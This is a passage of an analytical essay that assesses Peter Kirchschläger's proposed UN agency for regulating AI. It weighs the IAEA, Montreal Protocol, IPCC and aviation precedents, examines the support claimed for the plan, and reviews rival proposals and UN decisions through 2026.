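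If Lensa had still been released, Prisma Labs would have reported each year to an Enforcement Committee. Each committee would supervise one binding treaty, so governments would first have to negotiate a treaty that covered such apps. After consulting the company, the agency could send inspectors, who would have "access at all times to all places and data". The committee would then tell Prisma Labs to fix the fault. Yearly reporting is slow for an app like Lensa, which millions of people downloaded within weeks.

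If the company failed to act within a reasonable time, the agency could withdraw its assistance, suspend the company's membership rights, fine it, and report it to the UN's member states, the General Assembly and the Security Council. It could also "call for" the app to be disconnected, but someone else would have to do it. For a phone app, the quickest way would be for Apple and Google to remove it from their stores.

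Kirchschläger would set fines as a percentage of a company's profit before tax, or of a state's annual budget, but he doesn't give the percentages. Profit is the wrong basis because a company that makes a loss would pay no fine, and OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2024. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by using turnover. Fines on states could be too large to enforce. One per cent of the American federal budget is about 70 billion dollars, and nobody could make the United States pay it.

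### Who approves, and how many products?

Lensa would have needed a second permission. The principles require national regulators to approve products and research projects, but Kirchschläger also gives the agency the right to approve or forbid both. He describes it as a partner of the national regulators but doesn't say whose decision stands if the Swiss authority accepts an app and the agency rejects it. The EU has solved this problem for medicines by dividing the work. Some, including most new cancer drugs, need a single approval for the whole EU, and national authorities can decide on many of the others. Kirchschläger could adopt a similar division, with the agency handling only the most dangerous systems.

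Kirchschläger's proposal would need some limit on which systems require permission, because it sets no minimum size. A student's class project would require the same permission as a new model from Google. By the end of 2024, developers had shared more than a million models on the website Hugging Face. The US Food and Drug Administration, which does similar work to what he wants the agency to do, approved 50 new drugs that year.

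Kirchschläger does not propose a budget for the agency. He wants states and companies to set up an international fund, but it would invest in firms that build systems to help the agency do its job. Companies could therefore finance the software that screens their own applications.

### What the IAEA does

Much of the proposal's wording comes from the IAEA Statute, which explains an oddity in the design. Kirchschläger says the agency would apply safeguards to a state's or a company's activities "at that state actor's or nonstate actor's request", yet its inspectors could go anywhere at any time. In the Statute, these two rules are compatible because the state consents before inspectors come. Article III lets the IAEA apply safeguards to a state's nuclear activities if the state asks for them. Article XII gives inspectors access at all times, but only within projects that the IAEA assists or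 arrangements where the parties have requested safeguards, and only to people and places that deal with the items covered.

Kirchschläger kept the provision that safeguards be requested but dropped the limits on inspectors' access. Inspectors could question anyone whose job involves data-based systems, which by his definition includes most office workers. If a company had not requested safeguards, it might reasonably argue that inspectors had no right to enter, but the inspectors could cite their right of access to everything.

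The two agencies would also do different jobs. The IAEA mainly keeps track of nuclear material. States declare what they have, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and look for signs of anything undeclared. They work with definite quantities. For example, the IAEA thinks a state would need roughly eight kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. The IAEA doesn't license products, and national authorities decide whether a company may build or run a reactor. Article XII does let the IAEA approve a reactor's design, but only within assisted projects or on request, and only to check for military use, safety and whether safeguards would work. The model for market approval is therefore the drug regulator, as Kirchschläger partly acknowledges by citing the pharmaceutical industry.

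In the *Philosophies* article, Kirchschlaeger calls the IAEA an "institution with teeth". Under the IAEA's Statute, its board can tell a state to correct a violation, report it to the Security Council, cut off assistance, ask for materials back and recommend suspending its membership rights, but it cannot impose fines. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Ahmed and Kirchschlaeger are more cautious in a 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank group that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency. They list "limited enforcement mechanisms" among the IAEA's shortcomings, and call its inspections expensive and open to manipulation. Their remedies are binding agreements, better monitoring technology, independent verification and approval before sale. This account of the IAEA is more accurate, but it means the IAEA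 offers no precedent for the new agency's strongest powers.

Kirchschläger also gives the IAEA too much credit when he says that humanity "massively restricted" nuclear research and thereby prevented something worse. After the IAEA opened in 1957, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. Inspections, along with American and Soviet pressure on allies, helped slow the spread of weapons to new countries. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do.

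### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Uranium is heavy, radioactive and rare in its useful form, whereas anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it in minutes. Ahmed and Kirchschlaeger acknowledge that nuclear technology consists of tangible assets, while data and algorithms are intangible and move across borders. They assert that these features of data and algorithms would help the agency monitor systems and intervene. This is true of an online service but not of a file on someone's hard disk.

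The comparison works better for training models than for using them. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that such chips should occasionally save a record of the model in training, so that inspectors could later check what a company had done with them. An agency could use this method to enforce the ban on work towards super-data-based systems once those systems had been defined, but the method wouldn't catch an app such as Lensa.

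Data-based systems also have far more uses than nuclear technology. Kirchschläger himself makes this point against a rival model, the International Civil Aviation Organization. He doubts that one can compare a self-contained industry like aviation with a technology that cuts across all industries. But the nuclear industry is at least as self-contained as aviation, so the objection applies to his own model too. (Later in the *Philosophies* article he praises American aviation rules as proof that precise, strictly enforced regulation can help an industry to grow.)

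Kirchschläger would let companies join the agency because they, rather than governments, lead the development of AI. But the companies would also need a reason to join. The IAEA offers its members nuclear materials, equipment and expertise, with inspections as one of the conditions. Kirchschläger's agency would offer technical cooperation, which a poor country may want very much but Google hardly needs.

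Powerful states can stay out of the agency, as India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises did join, but they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries like Switzerland thoroughly but do very little inspection in the United States and China.

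### Pulling the plug

Kirchschläger replies that data-based systems are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. They need electricity and a flow of data, so people can cut their power or disconnect them. They also leave data traces while they run, so investigators can find out who is responsible.

This is fairly convincing for a service that a company runs in its own data centres. OpenAI could take ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023 because every request went through its own computers. Even for such a service, disconnection requires a government with power over the company, and it may hurt people if a hospital depends on the system.

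Enforcement fails for models whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Lensa app used such a model, Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. If the agency had shut down Lensa, its users could have downloaded Stable Diffusion and made the same pictures at home. The model runs on an ordinary gaming computer without an internet connection, since it has finished learning and needs no further data. To cut off its power, the police would have to find every computer that holds a copy. The data traces stay on the owner's machine, and the owner can delete them. Stability AI's software put an invisible watermark in each image, but users could switch it off by removing one line of code.

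The agency would have to act before a model is openly published, because nobody can recall it afterwards. This strengthens Kirchschläger's case for approval in advance, but it also makes the approval system fragile, since a single developer in a country outside the agency can publish a model for everyone.

### The ozone layer

Kirchschläger's other precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. States agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments enforced the rules despite resistance from companies, and the ozone hole is slowly closing. This is a better example than the IAEA because states gave up a profitable technology.

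The Montreal Protocol had the advantage of covering a list of chemicals. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, states calculate how much of each they produce, consume and trade, weight the amounts by how much they can damage the ozone layer, and report the figures every year. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising although states reported almost no production, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Copying an AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, and there is no common unit for comparing violations of privacy with violations of free speech.

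Industry could also replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job. Kirchschläger would probably say that human rights-based systems are the equivalent replacement. He argues, for example, that a company could make money from video calls without collecting or selling its users' data. This is plausible for video calls, which people can pay for directly, but a replacement is less plausible if more powerful models are banned, because customers want the power itself.

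Kirchschläger doesn't copy the protocol's trade restrictions, though they may be the part most useful for his purposes. The Stimson Center notes that members restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, which gives those states a reason to join. If the members of Kirchschläger's agency refused to admit unapproved systems to their markets, a company from a non-member country would need approval to sell there. If the EU, India and Japan were members, few large companies could ignore that requirement. But it would affect only systems that are sold, not those that people can download for free, such as Stable Diffusion.

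## Who has backed the proposal, and how it compares with rival plans

Only governments can create the agency, so Kirchschläger has spent years looking for people who might persuade them. His list of supporters includes the UN Secretary-General, a pope, the Dalai Lama and the head of OpenAI. They all wanted some kind of international action on AI, but only the Dalai Lama asked for Kirchschläger's agency, and some of the others wanted something quite different.

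### The campaign

In October 2023 Kirchschläger presented his proposal in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference. According to the transcript, IGF's *Promoting Human Rights through an International Data Agency* (2023), all five guest speakers supported the plan. His institute organised the session and supplied the moderator, so their support is not very surprising.

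The guests also wanted the agency to do different things. Migle Laukyte, from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, wanted it to collect assessments of how AI systems affect people's rights, so that other countries could learn from European ones. Kutoma Wakunuma of De Montfort University hoped it would compare national laws and derive one global standard from them. Yuri Lima, from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, wanted it to monitor the working conditions of people such as Kenyan content moderators and Congolese miners. The roboticist Frank Kirchner wanted common technical standards, and said governments should punish people for misusing AI, not for creating it. This conflicts with Kirchschläger's design, in which a company needs permission before it starts its research.

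Hyeoung Joo Kim of Chung-Ang University in Seoul pointed out that an agency supervising everyone's data would itself collect a great deal of data, so someone would have to supervise the agency. A doctoral student in the audience then raised the main ambiguity in the design, asking whether the model was the IAEA or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and what powers the agency would have. Kirchschläger replied that the IAEA could give "orientation" but needed adapting, then described an approval process like the one for medicines.

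In April 2024, Kirchschläger took the campaign to a wider audience with *AI needs UN oversight*, an opinion piece for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. He points out that the UN General Assembly had just agreed unanimously that people's rights must be protected throughout the life cycle of AI systems. He concludes that "the next step is obvious", namely to create his agency. But the resolution was easy to support because it is not binding. The United States, which drafted it, could support it without agreeing to inspections.

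That month his project also became a "champion" in a contest connected with the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, according to *International Data-Based Systems Agency* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The University of Lucerne announced this as a "UN prize". Champions are the finalists in each category, and the organisers select them partly by public online voting. The award brought publicity but doesn't commit the UN to anything.

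Kirchschläger also sought the G20's support, proposing with Ahmed in *Governing Global Existential AI Risks* that the UN set up the agency in partnership with the G20. The G20 leaders discussed AI in their declaration that November but did not take up the idea.

### The new book and the interviews of November 2026

Kirchschläger launched his book *Ethik der "KI"* ("Ethics of 'AI'") at the University of Lucerne on 30 November 2026. It is more combative than his journal articles. In it he warns that technology companies want to control humanity, and he calls for classrooms without AI. Heinzer reports that Kirchschläger believes AI systems monitor and manipulate people's behaviour, and that he advised listeners to think for themselves.

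On the day of the launch, the Austrian magazine *News* published an interview with Kirchschläger (Kromp, 2026). He told Kromp that if she had let a chatbot summarise the book, she would have become complicit in human-rights violations and environmental destruction. He also said that politicians who want to regulate technology companies are threatened with losing visibility in search engines, on social media and in chatbots before the next election. He made this serious accusation without naming a company or a politician. He also gave an inaccurate account of remarks by Sean Parker, Facebook's first president. According to Kirchschläger, Parker revealed that the founders began by asking how to make a lot of money quickly, and decided on an addictive product. Parker actually said in 2017 that they had asked how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible.

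Kromp writes in the introduction that Kirchschläger's proposals now have political support. Earlier that month, Kirchschläger told Kathpress that he saw "global momentum" for regulation based on human rights, and cited the growing protests against data centres as a sign of it. But people protesting against a data centre that is using up their groundwater want their water back, and a local authority can give them that without the UN's help. The list of supporters that Kirchschläger published in 2025 is a better guide to the political support for his proposals. It contains two UN officials and a group of former leaders, but no government.

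(The magazine also explains his abbreviation DS as "digital systems". If a sympathetic interviewer's magazine gets the term wrong, it has some way to go before it replaces "AI".)

### What the supporters said

| Who | What they called for | Did they name IDA? |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders, May 2023 | A treaty creating an "international AI safety agency" | No |
| António Guterres, June 2023 | Perhaps an AI agency inspired by the IAEA | No |
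| Volker Türk, July 2023 | Urgent action, with the UN bringing people together and advising | No |
| António Guterres, July 2023 | A new UN body, with three possible models | No |
| Pope Francis, message for January 2024 | A binding international treaty | No |
| The Dalai Lama, March 2025 | The agency and human rights-based systems | Yes, according to the campaign |
| Sam Altman, May 2023 | An IAEA for "superintelligence" | No |
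| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 | A regulator something like the IAEA | No |

Among politicians, UN Secretary-General Guterres comes closest to backing the proposal. In June 2023 he said he would be "favorable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. The following month he told the Security Council that he welcomed some states' calls for a new UN body, and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models. Kirchschläger cites this speech as support, although he rejects two of the three models.

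Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that the UN could play a central role in "convening key stakeholders and advising on progress", a much more limited role than approving products and fining companies.

The claim about Pope Francis is the most exaggerated. The University of Lucerne's *LZ* reports that he called for the creation of IDA in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty on AI and said that international organisations could help enforce such agreements. He also wanted people to strengthen bodies that examine the ethical issues or, if necessary, establish new ones. He didn't ask for a new UN agency. In the Project Syndicate article, Kirchschläger combines these separate remarks into a call for one institution to do all of this.

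His links to the Vatican have since become closer. University of Lucerne's *SRF NEWS Tagesschau* (2026) states that he became an adviser to Pope Leo XIV on 18 August 2026, while Kathpress describes him as an adviser to the Vatican department for integral human development. The post may give him a chance to win the Church's support for the agency, but popes have many advisers and don't adopt all their proposals.

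Kirchschläger's evidence for the Dalai Lama's support is a notice on the campaign's own website. There is no particular reason to doubt the notice, though it is not independent confirmation. However, the Dalai Lama does not represent a government, and China, whose agreement the agency would need, regards him as a separatist.

Altman's support is limited. The Project Syndicate article quotes his call for an authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", but omits the start of the sentence, where Altman and two OpenAI colleagues limited this authority to projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also wanted companies to be free to develop weaker models without licences or audits. In May 2025 Altman told a US Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful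 AI. Market approval is the first function of Kirchschläger's agency, so Altman now opposes a central part of the plan.

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called for an equivalent of the nuclear treaty that would "mediate among national licensing efforts", so he seems to leave licensing to states. He also wanted a regulator somewhat like the IAEA, but said it should avoid overreach. In October 2023 he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the model Kirchschläger considers too weak.

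### Did the Elders get the idea from him?

The Elders, a group founded by Nelson Mandela that includes former presidents and UN officials, support the proposed agency, according to the *ETH Zukunftsblog*. In 2024 Kirchschläger wrote that they had taken both of his main ideas, human rights-based systems and the agency, from his 2021 book. In 2025 he wrote only that they had endorsed his recommendations.

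The Elders' statement includes none of this, and it doesn't mention Kirchschläger, his book or IDA. The Elders do want AI to be consistent with human-rights treaties, and they do take the IAEA as a model, but they also name the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They want the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to draft the treaty. They also refer to a warning that AI industry leaders had signed the day before, which compared the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

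In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, gives the Elders' own account of how the statement came about. He writes that uncontrolled AI had become a more prominent threat since their previous meeting in October 2022, and that they considered what it meant for their programmes. He doesn't mention Kirchschläger either.

By then the comparison with the IAEA was also easy to find elsewhere. Altman and his colleagues had published theirs nine days before the Elders' statement, and newspapers had reported it widely. One of the Elders or their staff may have read Kirchschläger's book, but he offers no evidence that they did, and the public record contains none. The weaker claim of 2025 is also misleading, because the Elders reached a similar conclusion but didn't mention his recommendations, so they can't be said to have endorsed them.

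### Other designs for an agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made a similar proposal in *We, the Robots?* (2021), published in the same year as Kirchschläger's. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency, also modelled on the IAEA, would promote beneficial uses of AI and help states keep to a few red lines, above all against systems that people cannot control or contain. States would do most ordinary regulation, and the agency would need industry's cooperation. It would have much less to do than Kirchschläger's agency, which makes it easier to imagine. Chesterman also recognises that states accepted the IAEA after Hiroshima, and that AI has not yet given them a comparable shock.

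OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 is narrower still. Its agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies would follow the rules voluntarily at first, and countries could then make them compulsory. The agency would not cover Lensa, because the model behind it was far too small. The proposal would also suit OpenAI, since the harms its ordinary products cause would be left to national law.

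Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether each national regulator did this properly. Members could then refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries the chips they need. This organisation would have fewer than two hundred regulators to examine, whereas Kirchschläger's agency might have to examine more than a million models. The plan also includes trade restrictions similar to those in the Montreal Protocol, which Kirchschläger left out of his proposal.

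The plan by Trager and colleagues also has a weakness, because someone harmed by an app could complain only to a national regulator, and even a certified regulator can be slow or reluctant to act. Kirchschläger wants an agency that can act against a company when its government won't. Their plan also excludes military AI, while he would ban lethal automated weapons.

Two further proposals avoid problems in his design. Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* separates the two jobs that the student in Kyoto asked about. International bodies like the IAEA would promote peaceful uses and enforce limits, while national authorities would approve the most powerful systems, as the FDA approves medicines. The other proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sorts systems by risk:

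- low-risk systems need no internationally coordinated regulation;
- higher-risk systems need a licence based on common safety standards;
- very high-risk systems may be built and run only in a joint international laboratory;
- nobody may develop extremely dangerous systems until there are sufficient safety measures.

Under these rules, a student's class project would probably need no permission. The convention could also include a way to settle disputes, which companies would lack under Kirchschläger's plan. Someone would still have to assign each system to a group, and companies would have an incentive to argue for a lower one.

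Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the UN*, argues that the UN should not create an AI organisation without a specific mandate, and should start AI initiatives within its existing agencies instead. The World Health Organization, for example, already publishes guidance on AI in medicine. Kirchschläger could answer that his agency has a mandate to protect human rights, but that mandate covers almost everything, from weapons to job applications, so Nabil's objection still applies. However, some harms, such as those involving Lensa, have no clear place in any existing agency.

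### The climate panel and civil aviation

Kirchschläger says the IPCC is a poor model because it has no legal authority or enforcement power. It assesses research for governments, which then decide what to do. To support his criticism, he cites Türk's remark that the world waited too long on climate change. But Türk was blaming policymakers and AI developers for ignoring warnings, and a panel is hardly at fault when governments don't listen to it.

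Defenders of the IPCC model accept that it can't enforce rules, but say enforcement isn't its purpose. Geoff Mulgan and colleagues argued in 2023 for a Global AI Observatory, which would collect incident reports, keep a register of the most important systems and publish an annual report. In their view, governments need to agree on the facts before they can agree on regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt similarly argued that lawmakers don't yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

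Kirchschläger is right that information alone is not enough. Greenhouse-gas emissions have risen since the IPCC began work in 1988. But the Montreal Protocol, his own favourite example, shows that an expert panel and binding rules can work together. Under the protocol, governments must review their restrictions at least every four years, using assessments by scientific and technical panels. His agency would need such assessments too, especially to decide what counts as a "super-data-based system".

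Trager and colleagues have an answer to his objection that aviation, unlike AI, is a single industry, because ICAO is only one of their models. Another is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and assesses how well countries apply them. Criminals can launder money through banks, casinos, property or art, so the problem isn't confined to a single industry. The task force may put countries that do badly on a public list, which makes it harder and more expensive for them to do business abroad.

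ICAO also has more influence than its formal powers suggest. It audits national aviation authorities but cannot ground an airline. The United States, however, checks for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail can't open new routes to America. This puts pressure on countries to comply, because their airlines want access to a large market. A similar arrangement for AI might achieve more than an agency that can impose fines but can't collect them.

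### What the UN has decided

Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who then chaired the Elders, hoped it would be bold. While the advisory body was preparing its final report, she repeated the Elders' call for an "international AI safety body" in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

The advisory body published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and several other measures, but no agency with the power to enforce rules. It left open the possibility that states would need an institution to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Kirchschläger can reasonably argue that AI has become much more powerful since then, but the experts had considered an agency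 like his and decided it was too early.

Governments accepted the more modest proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact. The Elders welcomed its provisions on AI and urged the UN to set up the panel and the dialogue promptly. Their programme description, *Artificial intelligence*, mentions "a global norm-setting body", which need not have inspectors.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty members summarise research every year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Neither covers military uses. Together they provide some of the international cooperation that Kirchschläger wants, and the panel may help to identify dangers early. A fund for poorer countries, which the advisory body suggested, would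 add to this cooperation if governments paid for it. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can keep a product off the market, inspect a company or punish anyone.

In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the panel, which produces only an annual report. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, and American diplomats complained that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Given these objections, the United States is unlikely to let in inspectors.

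The UN's human-rights officials have moved closer to Kirchschläger's position on what to forbid. In September 2026 Türk called for red lines on AI. If states agreed on some, these would play the same role as the seven bans in Kirchschläger's principles, but someone would still have to enforce them. The Human Rights Council followed on 6 October with Resolution 63/15. The Council's resolutions can put pressure on governments and start investigations, but they don't bind states, and the Council can't license products or fine the companies that sell them.
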